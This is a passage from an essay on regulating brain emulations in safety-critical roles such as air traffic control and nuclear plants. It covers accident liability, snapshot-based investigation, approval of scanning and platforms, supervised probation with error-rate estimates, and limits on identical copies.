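Deciding who pays the victims of an accident is easier. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, and nuclear law in most countries makes the reactor's operator pay no matter who was at fault. If the emulation counts as a product, its builder may also be liable. A new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can hold manufacturers responsible for defects that arise later from updates or continued learning. Linssen and Koene also want clear liability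 for harm to the emulation itself, for instance from a poor upload or years of running at low fidelity.

The companies would then argue about who should pay, but investigators would have unusually good evidence. If an emulated controller put two aircraft on a collision course, they could restart her 1,000 times from a snapshot taken five minutes earlier. If she repeats the error once or twice, it was probably an ordinary slip, but if she repeats it 900 times, she has a misunderstanding. It may have come from the original person, from her work since the scan, or from a bad scan. Earlier snapshots would show whether she acquired it at work. To tell the other two causes apart, investigators would need the original's test records from before the scan, and those may not cover what she misunderstood.

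### A combined scheme

A regulator that wanted to allow emulations into safety-critical roles could take something from each system. It would begin by approving the scanning process, since it can't check the result synapse by synapse. Pillsbury describes how nuclear companies check drug-testing laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the companies already know. A regulator could similarly send a scanning company artificial tissue with known wiring, mixed in with real tissue. It could also require the company to emulate trained animals and show that the emulations kept the animals' skills. Even if the company had produced 30 human emulations without a serious defect, the true defect rate could still be as high as one in ten.

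The regulator would then approve the platform, meaning the simulator program and the computers. Engineers would trace the code to its requirements, run several sets of hardware and protect the snapshots against tampering. Linssen and Koene expect that emulations could generally move between companies whose models are comparable, and each move would need a new approval. Existing standards cover platform approval better than any other part of the scheme, but meeting them shows only that the program follows its equations, which could be wrong.

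An individual examination would come next, centred on the simulator test from Part 55, with far more trials than any person could sit. The examiner would choose the copy, keep the events secret and see the results of every run, including those the employer would prefer to discard. The quality of the list of events would still limit how much the results could show.

An emulation that passed would work on probation beside a licensed human who could take over. The 40 supervised hours that Part 55 requires of a returning operator would be far too few. Suppose a competent person makes one serious error in 10,000 hours and the emulation makes one in 1,000. The supervisor would have a 4 per cent chance of seeing an error in 40 hours and an 80 per cent chance in a 1,600-hour working year. In that year, twenty copies on probation at different plants would make about 32 errors in total, compared with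 about three for twenty people, so the difference would be obvious. But the supervisors would have to catch those errors, and some might have stopped watching closely by then.

Nuclear plants that don't rely on people for their core safety functions would be a safe place to start an emulated operator's probation. A new rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows a simpler, general form of operator licence at certain plants, particularly plants of this kind, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC has also proposed separate rules for very small reactors and asked for comments on running them remotely or autonomously. In September 2026 it proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff generally, according to *Nuclear Reactor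 Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). But a good record at a plant that doesn't depend on its operators would be weak evidence of how the emulation would handle an emergency at one that does.

Once in service, the emulation would repeat its tests at intervals set by an approved change plan, and would be restored to an earlier snapshot if its performance got worse. The employer would also watch for situations not listed in the safety case. Oefinger and colleagues propose that a simulator withhold results in such situations, and an emulated controller could similarly hand over to a human. But the human would have to take over during an unusual emergency, and might not have controlled traffic alone for months.

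Finally, the regulator would limit identical copies to contain common-cause failures. It could forbid two copies of one original in the same control room, and let no original fill more than perhaps 10 per cent of a country's posts, so that it could withdraw all that person's copies without closing the airspace. Each builder would need a limit too, in case all its emulations shared a flaw. Employers would press for exceptions as soon as one emulation proved better than the rest. The regulator would find these exceptions hard to refuse, because every post the best emulation wasn't allowed to fill would go to a worker who made more everyday mistakes.
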